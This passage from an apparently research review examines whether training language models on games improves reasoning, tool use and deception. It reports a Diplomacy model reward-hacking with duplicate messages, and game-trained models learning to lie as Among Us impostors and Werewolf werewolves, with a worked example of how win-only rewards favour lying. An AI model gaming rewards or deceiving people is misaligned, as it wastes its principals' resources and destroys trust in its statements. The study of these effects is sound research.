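Judging by the game records, the base model did seem to have this problem. Before training, its games lasted an average of 1.69 moves, and it wrote about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning for each one. Nobody can win tic-tac-toe in two moves, so many games probably ended because a player gave an invalid reply. After 128 training steps, games lasted an average of 7.63 moves and the reasoning was less than half as long. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained model won 17.5 percent of its tic-tac-toe games,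 while a player that moved at random won 24.5 percent.

Some of Octothinker's improvement on GPQA-Diamond may come from giving a usable answer more often. The test offers four choices per question, so guessing should score 25 percent. Octothinker scored below that before training, at 22.1 percent, and reached 33.8 percent after.

The three games also had almost the same effect on MMLU-Pro, even though Liu and colleagues chose them to teach different skills. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 47.2 before training. After training on only one game, it scored 57.7 with tic-tac-toe, 57.7 with poker and 57.0 with negotiation. A shared cause, such as better-organised answers, explains this more easily than three separate skills.

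Training the same base model on maths problems, with a reward for correct answers, brought much of the same benefit and raised its average on the eight tests to 46.0. Playing games before the maths training raised the final score to 46.5, and playing them afterwards raised it to 48.1. Games therefore added at most 2.1 points when combined with maths training, compared with 10.5 points when added to the base model alone. The benefits could overlap because both kinds of training improve reasoning or because both teach the model to finish its answers.

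Differences in how researchers run the tests can also change scores by more than the training does. Before game training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 73.4 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when Liu and colleagues tested it, but 63.2 when Li and colleagues did. Self-play on the three games raised the first score by only 4.8 points.

A related objection is that nearly any reward might help a base model. Liu and colleagues discuss this with reference to a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues on "spurious rewards", which don't track the quality of a model's answers but may still strengthen useful behaviour it already has. If that were the whole explanation, the choice of opponent should hardly matter. But training against a random player collapsed, and models that learned poker against a fixed opponent scored below the untrained model's average of 34.0, with 29.6 after training against Mistral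 Small 3 and 33.4 after training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Self-play on poker reached 43.4.

These failures are also evidence against the idea that games only teach models how to present an answer, since every version of the training required the same reply format. The model trained against Gemini improved from 47.2 to 55.5 on MMLU-Pro, close to the self-play model's 57.7. On AMC-23 it fell from 42.4 to 29.8, while the self-play model rose to 61.2. Better presentation could account for most of the self-play model's gain on MMLU-Pro, but it is a poor explanation for its gain in mathematics.

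### How much comes from the teacher?

Li and colleagues provide the best comparison between games and other training material. They started with distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Qwen3-32B was always the teacher, and its examples came from the collection of 29 games, the three original games alone, or non-game problems in logic, spatial reasoning and competition mathematics. Each set of examples contained about the same amount of text.

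For the non-game set, the researchers kept only solutions with the correct answer and removed problems that resembled the test questions. They then gave every model 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic, and spatial reasoning and tracking. The final column is for models that had already learned from the larger collection and then trained on it again through self-play.

| Model | Before | Non-game problems | Three games | 29 games | 29 games, then self-play |
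|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitating the teacher's games added 17.0 points and imitating its solutions to other problems added 15.3, leaving a difference of 1.7 points that could be due to something specific to games. The difference was 3.1 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 3.3 for GLM, but Mistral did 5.8 points better with the non-game problems. Across the four models, imitating games added an average of only 0.6 points more than imitating the other solutions.

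The gains on knowledge tests also suggest that the model was learning to use abilities it already had. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 52.2 to 61.1 after it learned from games, even though the games don't teach subjects like history or chemistry. Its average on all 13 tests also stopped improving after about 1,000 recorded games.

More surprisingly, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.7 on the mathematics tests after training on games and 40.6 after training on the other problems, even though 43 percent of those problems were competition mathematics. Many of the new games involve arithmetic, such as adding up cards and comparing remainders. Li and colleagues think this is why the new games helped with mathematics more than the three original games did.

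Another possible reason is the length of the examples. The two sets contained similar amounts of text, but the game set had 8,208 records and the non-game set 40,042, so the average game record was about five times as long. Both training runs made the same number of 32-record updates, so the model trained on games processed much more text and saw longer stretches of reasoning. On the other hand, only the non-game examples had been checked for correct answers, which should have helped the model trained on them. These differences make it hard to conclude much from a gap of 1.7 points.

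With the number of records held constant, going from 4 families of games to 23 raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5. Anyone training on games therefore has reason to use many kinds, even if other material from the same teacher would work almost as well.

Self-play then added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Part of this could be noise, since two runs on Qwen3-4B-Base that differed only in one minor setting were up to 1.7 points apart at the same stage of training. Li and colleagues also chose each self-play model from several versions saved during training, but always used the final version of the distilled models, which tends to favour self-play.

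Distillation and self-play together raised Qwen3-4B-Base by 19.4 points. The teacher's non-game examples could produce 15.3 of those points on their own. The remaining 4.1 points, about a fifth of the total, are a generous estimate of what games contributed, because more practice on non-game problems might also have produced some of them.

### When game training fails or does harm

Mistral-Nemo-Instruct gained nothing from the three original games. Its average went from 43.1 to 42.7 after distillation and 42.9 after self-play. On GPQA-Diamond it fell from 32.2 to 16.9 after distillation, well below chance, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. The non-game examples raised its overall average by more than 10 points, so the model could learn from this teacher but got little from the teacher's game examples.

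*PLAYPEN* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) looked more broadly for skills that a model might lose. In the dialogue-game experiment described earlier, the researchers also tried preference training with DPO and tested the trained models on grammar, word meaning, general knowledge and reasoning.

Horst and colleagues found that imitation damaged skills outside the games it had covered. They credit only GRPO with balanced improvement and no loss of skills, even though it used the fewest training examples. It used 5,488, while imitation used 7,079 and the two versions of DPO used 10,123 and 87,626.

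Liu and colleagues found the same contrast in models that could already reason well. Imitating a teacher's games lowered DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B's average by 2.1 points and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's by 2.4, while self-play slightly improved both. A likely reason is that imitation replaces a model's own way of reasoning with the teacher's, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts replies the model already tends to write. But GLM-4-9B had already learned to follow instructions and still gained 10.8 points from imitation, so imitation doesn't always harm such models.

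### Comparisons that are still missing

The most direct test of the objection about rewards would be to repeat self-play but choose the winner at random. The model would play the same games, reply in the same format and receive the same number of rewards, but winning would no longer depend on good play. Training against a random opponent doesn't test the objection, because good moves still make winning more likely. A second version could reward every legal move equally, to measure how much the model gains just from learning to complete a valid reply.

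Li and colleagues compared games with other problems only during distillation, so their comparison doesn't show whether games add anything at the next stage, self-play. They could test this by training one copy of a distilled model through self-play and another on problems with checkable answers, with the same amount of computation for each.

Experiments on instruction-tuned models should also report scores from before the game training. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with and without their reasoning grades, and it scored 82.2 on MATH-500 with the grades and 79.4 without them. They don't report the original model's score, so both versions might be better or worse than the original. Liu and colleagues measured 91.2 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 without further training, but the two papers may have used different versions of the model or different test settings.

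## Does playing games make models better at using tools?

*SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, lists what a model has to learn: when to call a tool, which one to call, what arguments to give it and how to use the result. For example, a support agent might format a call to a refund function correctly but be wrong to make it because the shop's rules don't allow a refund.

In the self-play experiments on reasoning, the model wrote its moves as text. The Diplomacy model from Good Start Labs did everything through tool calls, including talking to the other players, so it comes closest to a direct test of whether games teach tool use.

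### A Diplomacy player with twelve tools

In December 2025, Good Start Labs trained Qwen3-235B to play France in Diplomacy against six copies of Grok-4-fast, an xAI model that stayed the same throughout. The company trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the original model's behaviour. The model played a text version of the game that Duffy, Paech and colleagues present in *Democratizing Diplomacy* as a way for ordinary language models to play without special training. It had 12 tools for looking up the board and the legal orders, sending and reading messages, keeping a diary, consulting the rulebook, submitting orders and ending the current phase.

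A game lasted ten phases, with at most 40 turns in each. In a movement phase, players negotiate and order their units to move. Retreat and adjustment phases then deal with the consequences. France starts with three supply centres, and the reward for a phase was

reward = 1.0 × Δc + 0.2 × (c − 3) + 0.02 × m − penalties

Here c is the number of centres France holds, Δc is the change in c during the phase and m is the number of messages France sends in a movement phase. The penalties were 0.05 for each message in a retreat or adjustment phase, 0.1 for each malformed tool call and 0.5 if the record of the game grew too long.

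Suppose France captures a fourth centre and sends three messages in a movement phase. It earns 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.06 = 1.26. Keeping the centre for another five phases earns a further 1.0, and so does sending fifty messages, whatever they contain. The only term that directly concerns tool use is the penalty for malformed calls, so a well-formed call to the wrong tool lowers the reward only if it leads to a loss of territory.

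Training used GRPO, with 16 games in each group and eight groups per update. It stopped after 25 of the 240 planned updates, when the model had played 3,184 games over 95 hours.

| Update | Average reward | Centres | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 3.93 | 117 |
| 6 | 4.39 | 4.29 | 140 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 4.68 | 170 |
| 18 | 6.42 | 4.81 | 181 |
| 24 | 7.01 | 4.87 | 221 |

The reward more than tripled while France gained less than one extra centre, so part of the increase probably came from sending more messages. If the table counts centres at the end of the game, and France rarely lost a centre it had captured, territory could account for at most 1.87 + 10 × 0.2 × 1.87 = 5.61 of the final 7.01 points. The remaining points, at least 1.4, would have come from messages, the only other source of positive reward. Earning 1.4 points that way takes about 70 messages per game.

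These figures are training rewards, and Good Start Labs notes that the run had no separate test on games outside the training. The opponents were always Grok-4-fast, so the model may have become better at Diplomacy in general or only at playing against Grok-4-fast. The fixed opponents in the self-play experiments create the same uncertainty.

### What changed during training

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 6,400 games from two training runs with the same base model and nearly identical settings. Two of the six authors, including Duffy, work at Good Start Labs, so the analysis is not independent, although the paper does describe problems with the training.

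Only one of the two runs improved. Their rewards were about the same until the ninth update, but at the sixth they had already begun to differ in their use of the function that ends a phase. The successful model was learning to call it, while the other never learned to use it correctly. This is the clearest sign that the training taught the model something about tools, but it concerns one function in one game, and two runs are too few to show how often the training fails.

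The researchers found this difference with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many matching a recognisable idea. They ran the game transcripts through a different model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and looked for features that became more or less common in the player's writing during training. The features therefore describe the player's text and don't show what was happening inside the player. Another language model grouped related features into hypotheses, such as that the player increasingly talked like Napoleon.

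In a second approach, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the games and Claude Opus 4.5 proposed hypotheses from the summaries.

#### Repeated messages

One feature showed that the model had started sending duplicate messages. This is reward hacking, since each message in a movement phase earned a reward of 0.02 whether or not it contained anything new. More surprisingly, the model also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A keyword search of the transcripts confirmed both patterns.

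Yan and colleagues think the habit of repeating messages spread to a similar action that brought no reward. The two behaviours did increase together, but they would also have done so if the model had become more repetitive in general. Either way, the tool calls were well-formed but useless, and a customer-support agent with the same habit might send a customer the same message several times or log one complaint twice.

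#### Pacts and planned attacks

To test a hypothesis, the researchers gave three language models two short samples of the player's writing, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which. They then asked again with the hypothesis included. If the answers improved by more than chance would explain, the hypothesis passed.

Twenty-six of the 29 hypotheses built from grouped features passed, including those about the imperial persona and switching to foreign languages, but only 3 of the 14 hypotheses from the summaries did. One of the failed hypotheses was that the model increasingly proposed pacts while secretly planning to attack the same countries. It raised the judges' accuracy by 26.7 percentage points, but the p-value was 0.653, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

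That p-value measures whether the hypothesis helped a judge tell early writing from late writing, so it doesn't establish whether the model broke more pacts. The judge saw samples of only 250 tokens, which will rarely contain both a promise and the plan to break it. In a similar test with human volunteers, a hypothesis about increasing deception lowered accuracy from about 48 to 25 percent, but that test used only five pairs of samples per hypothesis. A better test would compare each promise with the orders the model later submitted.

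The evidence on tool errors has the same weakness. The summaries suggested that the model had less trouble submitting orders as training went on, but volunteers who received this hypothesis never picked the right sample. Counting the rejected calls at each update would show directly whether these errors became less common.

#### Giving the lessons as instructions

Yan and colleagues also took ten behaviours from their analysis, such as building coalitions and issuing ultimatums, and described them in the instructions for an untrained model. Its average game score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, or 14 percent. So a written description may give a model some of the benefit of training, for far less than the roughly $30,000 the researchers report for it.

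The result is weaker than it looks. The paper describes ten games with the added instructions and ten without, and gives a p-value of 0.006. If its ± figures are standard deviations, that p-value requires twenty games in each condition. With ten, the p-value would be slightly above 0.05.

### The customer-support claim

Duffy claims gains of over 10 percent on other games, including Hanabi and Wordle, and better results on Tau2 and AssetOpsBench.

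The claim is plausible for Tau2, which tests the model as a customer-service agent. The model talks with a simulated customer over many turns, uses tools that change the company's records and has to follow the company's rules. A Diplomacy player also has to look things up, keep track of a long conversation and act at the right moment. But it can also win by pressuring other players, and its reward encouraged it to send more messages.

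The published evidence is too thin to test the claim. Duffy shows the improvements in a graph, but the text gives no scores for the two work-related tests. He doesn't say how many runs there were or how the company set up the tests. It's also unclear whether the model he describes is the one from the 25-update run, although "thousands of rounds" would fit its 3,184 games.

These details matter because even the 10 percent figure for other games is ambiguous. If a model starts at 40 out of 100, a 10 percent improvement brings it to 44, but an improvement of 10 percentage points brings it to 50. An overall score on Tau2 can also hide large differences between its parts. When *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) retested an 8-billion-parameter model trained on simulated customer-service conversations, it scored 62.5, 50.0 and 15.0 on the three parts. The score can also depend on which model plays the customer.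 *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) used GPT-4.1, and another model might be easier or harder to help.

A high score on Tau2 doesn't guarantee broad skill with tools. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) automatically generated harder tasks with a wider range of tool sequences, and models with near-maximum scores on Tau2 did worse on them.

Duffy's publisher, Every, also has a stake in the result. *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025) announced Every's investment in Good Start Labs, which produces game-based training data for leading AI labs. Duffy also reports that Arcee, an American developer of open models, trains its Trinity models on the Diplomacy environment. Arcee's decision is evidence of demand for the product, but it doesn't show that the training improves customer support.

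Outside researchers could check the claim, because the company has published the adapter. They would run the original model and the trained one on the same Tau2 and AssetOpsBench tasks, with the same simulated customer, and repeat the tests enough times to measure how much the scores vary between runs. They could also check whether the trained model now addresses customers as an emperor, since nothing in the training penalised it for drifting from its original behaviour.

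### Puzzle games and online shopping

Better-documented experiments have tested whether puzzle games help with WebShop, a simulated online shop where a model must find and buy a product that matches a request. The model has to search, read pages and choose actions over several turns. It doesn't have to follow company rules or handle changing requests, as it would in customer support, so WebShop covers only part of tool use.

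The results conflict. According to *GlyphBench*, the original lmgame-Bench study (Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on Tetris or Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, improved performance on WebShop, planning problems and other games.

In *CAST*, however, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on games with standard methods did not improve its average success at online shopping tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 separately on Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a traffic jam, then tested it on WebShop without further training. The original model succeeded on 18.8 percent of the shopping tasks. After game training with four existing methods, it averaged between 16.6 and 17.9 percent.

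GRPO raised the models' average success rate on puzzles of familiar difficulty from 16.6 to 44.9 percent, but their WebShop average fell slightly to 17.5. A model can therefore become much better at a game without becoming better at an unrelated multi-step task.

#### Feedback on every move

Wang and colleagues improved the result by giving the model feedback on each move. Their games have solvers, ordinary programs that can calculate the shortest route to a win from any position. If N is the number of steps left, the credit for a move is

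credit = N(before) − N(after)

Suppose a Sokoban puzzle is 12 steps from a solution. A good move leaves 11 steps and earns +1, while a move that makes no progress earns 0. Pushing a box into a corner where it can't be recovered makes the puzzle impossible and earns −12, a loss of one point for each step that remained.

Such large penalties could dominate training, so the researchers compress the credit with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which turns +1 into 0.88 and −12 into −3.18. The fatal push then counts about 3.6 times as much as a good move, instead of 12 times. After adjusting for differences in scale between games, they multiply the credit by 0.1 and add it to the usual advantage for winning or losing.

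The table shows success on WebShop after training on each game. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and the solver-guided method adds the extra credit to DAPO.

| Trained on | GRPO | DAPO | Solver-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 20.4% | 17.5% | 23.2% |
| Minesweeper | 14.0% | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Rush Hour | 18.0% | 13.6% | 19.7% |
| Average | 17.5% | 16.6% | 22.7% |

Solver guidance beat DAPO with every game and averaged 3.9 points above the original model's 18.8 percent. It also raised the average on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, from 30.2 to 37.9 percent. The figures are averages of three training runs, so they are more convincing than results from a single run, but the transfer table doesn't show how much the runs varied.

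Solver guidance probably helps by stopping training from rewarding bad moves in games the model happened to win. That could encourage the model to think about the consequences of each action, which is also useful when shopping. However, the experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the gain after Rush Hour was less than one point even though the model had become much better at the game.

Diplomacy has no such solver, because the value of a move depends on what six other players will do. On Rush Hour, Wang and colleagues replaced the exact solver with a neural network trained to estimate how good a position was, and it worked almost as well. A similar network might give feedback on Diplomacy moves, but it would have to account for promises and alliances as well as the board.

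#### When Sokoban makes shopping worse

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Meta, found larger losses. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment at a time, tested it in the others, and ran each experiment three times. They started with two versions of the model. One had been trained briefly on WebShop with reinforcement learning, and the other had also been trained to imitate examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory).

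| Starting version | WebShop before | After training on Sokoban | After training on ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief WebShop practice | 34.4% | 15.0% | 15.2% |
| With added imitation | 38.3% | 34.0% | 30.5% |

Training on Sokoban more than halved the first version's success at WebShop, a shopping task. Training on household tasks did as much damage, so the harm isn't unique to games. The original Llama model could hardly do WebShop, and the first version had learned it in 20 steps of training. Much of the drop may therefore be the loss of a recently learned skill once the model trained on something else. The second version had seen more examples of WebShop and lost much less.

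Liu, Guan and colleagues ranked Sokoban among the better training environments for preserving other skills. The ranking is relative, so an environment can do well by causing smaller losses than the others. The researchers suggest that Sokoban does well because its positions contain a lot of information and its puzzles require long plans. They found that realism mattered less, since the realistic household simulation came last. They compared only four environments, so they rightly treat the pattern as suggestive.

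The researchers tested part of their explanation by adding irrelevant details to what the model read in half of the training episodes, so that it had to pick out the information it needed. After Sokoban training with these distractions, the two versions scored 24.8 and 37.0 percent on WebShop, compared with 15.0 and 34.0 percent without them. Both still scored lower than they had before training.

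How a game presents its positions can also matter. The Llama model made little progress when the Sokoban board was shown as a grid of symbols, as in earlier work, so the researchers listed the coordinates of each wall and box instead. When a model trained on a game shows no transfer, a useful first check is whether it could read the board.

These studies used different models, methods and starting points, which could explain why lmgame-Bench found an improvement and the others often didn't. Together, they give little reason to expect that reinforcement learning on a puzzle game will reliably make a model better at shopping tasks. The solver-guided result is the best evidence that it can help, but it needs independent replication.

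### Format and judgement

When game training improves a model's score on a tool-use test, the model may only have learned to write valid calls. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, fails 20 because of malformed calls, and solves half of the other 80, for a score of 40. If training cuts the failures from malformed calls to 5 and the agent still solves half of the rest, its score rises to 47.5 even though its decisions haven't improved.

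The Diplomacy reward encouraged better formatting by penalising malformed tool calls, but many other exercises could teach the same thing with fewer resources. Better formatting also explained most of GRPO's gain on unfamiliar dialogue games.

The call format may not carry over either. The Diplomacy model writes its calls as marked-up text, while the original Qwen model also has a built-in format for function calls. Good Start Labs notes that the adapter is meant to be used with the instructions and set of tools from its training. Testing the model in another format could make it look worse than it is, while testing it in the trained format could give it an advantage. *Trajectory2Gym* deals with this by testing each public model with its usual prompts and call format.

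A study of tool use could report the stages separately:

- how many calls the program accepted
- how many of those used the right tool with the right arguments
- how often the model called a tool when it should have asked a question or done nothing
- whether it changed course after a tool returned an error

The third measure is especially important for a model trained on Diplomacy. Its games grew from 117 to 221 turns, and it had an incentive to keep sending messages. Unnecessary messages do almost no harm in Diplomacy, but a customer support model can cancel an order by making a tool call it didn't need.

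A control like the one proposed for reasoning could also distinguish improvements in judgement from improvements in formatting tool calls. Researchers would train one model with the full Diplomacy reward and another with a reward only for valid calls, then test both with unfamiliar tools.

### Practising with simulated tools

Developers who want better tool use can also train for it directly. They build a simulated workplace with a database, a set of functions, and tasks that a program or another model can check, then train the model there with reinforcement learning. As in a game, the model has goals and receives scores, but it practises the kind of work it will later do.

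Two projects report results on outside tests. In *Corecraft*, the simulated business described earlier, GLM 4.6 handles customer-support tasks written by experts. In the other project, Surge AI trained a model in its own office simulations. Both projects used Tau2 and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model makes the right function calls.

| Project | New tasks in its own simulation | Tau2 | BFCL |
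|---|---|---|---|
| Corecraft | +11.4 points | +7.4% (retail part only) | +4.5% (parallel calls only) |
| Surge AI | +17.3 points | +5.3 points | +3.5 points |

Surge AI's model, like Corecraft's, improved most in its own simulation. *Corecraft* reports that its model's pass rate on new tasks in its own simulation rose from 25.4 to 36.8 percent, so the model still fails most of them. Surge AI has an interest in showing that its environments work, as does Good Start Labs. But Surge AI gives the size of each improvement, including the modest ones, which makes its claim easier to assess than Duffy's.

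Surge AI also changed how it gave rewards. At first, its model had to meet every requirement of a task to get any reward, and only 16.8 percent of the training tasks produced one. Rewarding the model for the share of requirements it met raised this to 82.7 percent. Like the solver's feedback on Sokoban moves, partial credit lets the model learn from failed attempts.

The training method matters for tool use, as it does for games. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), the longer account of the Corecraft project, cites an earlier study, ToolRL, in which training with GRPO improved on the original models by 17 percent. Models trained this way handled unfamiliar tools better than models trained only to imitate examples. Imitation may still be enough if the examples are varied. *Trajectory2Gym* tests this on five sizes of Qwen3, using synthetic conversations that cover many combinations of tool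 calls.

Simulated workplaces are also becoming easier to build. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* uses a free model with 8 billion parameters to simulate the whole environment, including the tools, so the developer doesn't have to program every function. But the simulator can make mistakes, and the model being trained could learn to exploit them. A board game has an advantage here because its rules are fixed and a program can apply them exactly.

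The scores from these projects don't show how much better or worse games are as training, because the projects used different models, amounts of training and versions of the tests. A fair comparison would train copies of one model for the same length of time, some on a game and some in a simulated workplace, and test them all with tools that neither group had used. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) already includes the necessary kinds of environment, with web navigation and search alongside a crafting game and a grid world. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) covers a similar mix that includes WebShop.

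Training in the simulated workplace would probably work better, since it resembles the test more closely, but Liu, Guan and colleagues' results are a reason to run the experiment anyway. Training on household chores preserved their model's ability to shop no better than training on pushing boxes around a grid, even though chores look more like practical work.

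## Does training to win make models better at deceiving?

A puzzle such as Sokoban has nobody to deceive, but in Werewolf or Diplomacy, players act partly on what others tell them, so a false message can decide the game. The rules usually allow bluffing, and a model that bluffs well is playing well. Developers who train models on such games need to know how much better the models get at deceiving, and whether they also get better at detecting deception.

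### How winning rewards a lie

If the only reward in training is for winning, the truth of a message matters only through its effect on the other players.

In Among Us, for example, impostors secretly kill crewmates, who hold meetings to vote the impostors out. Suppose a model playing an impostor admits a kill in half of its games and claims to have been in another room in the other half. It wins 5 percent of games when it confesses and 50 percent when it lies. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average reward is −0.9 for confessing and 0 for lying. The average over all the games is −0.45, so lying has an advantage of +0.45 and confessing has an advantage of −0.45. Training will therefore make the model more likely to lie, although nobody told it to.

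Lying helps the impostor because some crewmates believe the lie, so the reward for deception depends on how easily they are fooled. If they ignored everything the impostor said, or could check its story on a camera, lying would earn no more than confessing. In self-play, the crewmates are copies of the model, and training also rewards them for detecting lies. The model can then get better at both lying and detecting lies, and lying may earn less as the crewmates become more suspicious.

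Models also deceive in games they haven't been trained on. The most successful models in Duffy's Diplomacy contest lied and betrayed their allies. An experiment on the effect of training therefore has to show that a model deceives better or more often after training than before.

### Separate ratings for deceiving and detecting

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) covers 2,054 games of a text version of Among Us, played by 18 models that were popular in April 2025. Each game had five crewmates and two impostors. Crewmates could win by finishing their tasks or voting out both impostors, while impostors won by outnumbering the crewmates or lasting 50 steps. The models received the rules but no suggestion to deceive anyone.

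The impostors worked this out for themselves, and they didn't always need to lie. One impostor, played by Llama 3.3, killed a crewmate and then decided to call an emergency meeting to shift attention to the other players.

Every model had one rating for its games as an impostor, called deception Elo, and another for its games as a crewmate, called detection Elo. Elo ratings come from chess and depend on results and the strength of the opposition. All models started at 1,500. Before each result, the formula estimates an impostor's chance of winning:

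E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R) / 400))

R is the impostor's rating and C is the average rating of the crewmates. After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the impostor's expected chance of winning. For example, an impostor rated 1,600 that faces crewmates with an average rating of 1,500 has a 64 percent chance of winning. It gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it doesn't.

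Models trained on tasks with reinforcement learning were mostly much better impostors than other models, but only about as good at playing crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models are getting better at deceiving but not at detecting deception.

This comparison of existing models doesn't isolate the effect of training on games, because the models with reinforcement learning also tended to be newer and more capable in other ways. To do that, researchers would have to train copies of one model with and without the game.

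The ratings themselves could also produce part of the gap. One of five crewmates has less influence on the result than one of two impostors, so good and bad crewmates end up with similar ratings. On the published chart, detection ratings run from roughly 1,400 to 1,550 and deception ratings from roughly 1,350 to 1,650. A model strong in both roles would therefore tend to get a higher rating for deception than for detection.

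The researchers also tested whether they could detect deception from a model's internal activity. They trained a simple classifier on examples unrelated to Among Us and applied it to Phi-4, a Microsoft model. Given one deceptive and one honest speech from the game, it would rate the deceptive one as more suspicious about 98 percent of the time. However, the speeches labelled deceptive were almost exactly the speeches given by impostors, so the classifier may have partly detected the role rather than the deception. The researchers also found internal features that indicated deception, but adjusting them did not make the model lie less.

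### Do impostors win by deceiving?

Deception Elo counts wins, but an impostor can win without fooling anyone, for example by killing quickly or staying out of sight until time runs out. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) therefore introduces AmongUs-X, a version of Among Us that measures what the players believe.

Before and after each meeting, every player states how likely each of the others is to be an impostor. An impostor's score for deception is the average drop in the crewmates' suspicion:

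ΔS = average of (suspicion before the meeting − suspicion after it)

If three crewmates rate an impostor's probability of guilt at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a meeting and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 after it, ΔS is −0.1, meaning the impostor has made itself look more guilty.

In 1,920 games of self-play, this happened on average to all 21 models, with scores ranging from −0.167 to −0.005. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, so weak or outdated players don't explain the result.

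Another 6,798 games paired different models. Crewmates' success correlated strongly (0.81) with how accurately they identified impostors. Impostors' success had a correlation of only 0.22 with lowering suspicion and 0.47 with a measure that combines kills and survival. Impostors win by killing crewmates and staying alive, so the 0.47 correlation is less informative than it looks.

Mirakhor also reports that larger open models were better at detecting impostors but no better at deceiving crewmates, which is nearly the opposite of the conclusion from the Elo ratings. Three models in the self-play games appear both with and without extended reasoning, and they point the same way:

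| Model | Detection score without reasoning | With reasoning | ΔS without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.845 | 0.856 | −0.078 | −0.123 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.809 | 0.822 | −0.037 | −0.056 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.818 | 0.851 | −0.034 | −0.116 |

With reasoning, each model identified impostors better, and its own impostors attracted more suspicion. But the crewmates and impostors were copies of the same model, so the impostors may have lied just as well to crewmates who were better at catching them.

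A negative score also doesn't mean that lying failed, because crewmates share real observations at a meeting, which should increase suspicion of the real impostor whatever it says. An impostor that stayed silent or confessed might have done even worse. Measuring the effect of a lie would require replaying the same meeting with a different speech from the impostor.

AmongUs-X also gives impostors ready-made lies to choose from, such as a false alibi, an accusation against a particular crewmate or a claim that the victim was alive in another room shortly before the kill. It checks what players say about their movements against the game's records and tells the listeners when it detects a lie. The benchmark therefore tests how well models use prepared lies on crewmates who get help detecting some of them. In ordinary play, models have to invent their own stories and listeners have to find the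 contradictions themselves.

The reason for these changes is that counting falsehoods alone would exaggerate how often models deceive. Crewmates have little reason to lie, yet about 26 percent of their messages contained invented details when the program did not check speeches before the other players heard them, compared with about 8 percent when it did. Many false statements in these games are therefore mistakes.

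### Training werewolves and villagers

Ye and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they trained a model on Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and measured how its play changed.

The training rewarded concealment because speeches were rated in the KTO stage by the other players' votes. A werewolf's speech counted as desirable if the others didn't vote the werewolf out. The separate check for contradictions discourages careless lies more than convincing ones, since a werewolf who claims to be the seer doesn't contradict anything the villagers can see.

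The earlier imitation stage had already taught the model to deceive. Its material included experts' advice on how werewolves can impersonate the seer. In one recorded game, a werewolf claims to be the seer and falsely accuses another player. It then reasons in writing that it must vote against that player, because a real seer would do so and the villagers would otherwise stop trusting it.

To see what KTO added, the researchers had both versions of the 72-billion-parameter model play against GPT-4o. They measured a werewolf's deception by the mistakes GPT-4o made as a villager.

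| Skill | Measure | Imitation only | After KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Villagers' votes that went to a werewolf | 66.3% | 72.7% |
| Detecting | Seer identified a werewolf | 60.0% | 75.7% |
| Detecting | Witch poisoned a werewolf | 48.0% | 72.0% |
| Deceiving | GPT-4o villagers abstained from voting | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Deceiving | GPT-4o seer identified a werewolf (lower is better for the werewolf) | 60.4% | 57.4% |
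| Deceiving | GPT-4o witch poisoned a villager | 32.0% | 48.0% |
| Deceiving | GPT-4o guard protected a werewolf | 33.6% | 34.7% |

Every measure moved toward better play, but detection improved more, and more consistently, than deception. The one large change in deception was that GPT-4o's witch poisoned more villagers. If those percentages come from 50 games each, the witch made this mistake in 16 games before KTO and 24 after. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

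Training on both roles seems to have improved both skills, without the bias towards deception that the Among Us ratings suggest. One likely reason is that the training also rewarded detection, for instance by labelling votes against werewolves as desirable. But the comparison covers only the KTO stage. It doesn't include the original model from before imitation training, and imitation may have produced most of the skill at deceiving.

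The trained model also played 20 games against teams of experienced human players. It won seven of ten as the werewolves and five of ten as the villagers. It could compete with people in both roles, but ten games per role are too few to tell which role it played better.

### A game the model had not practised

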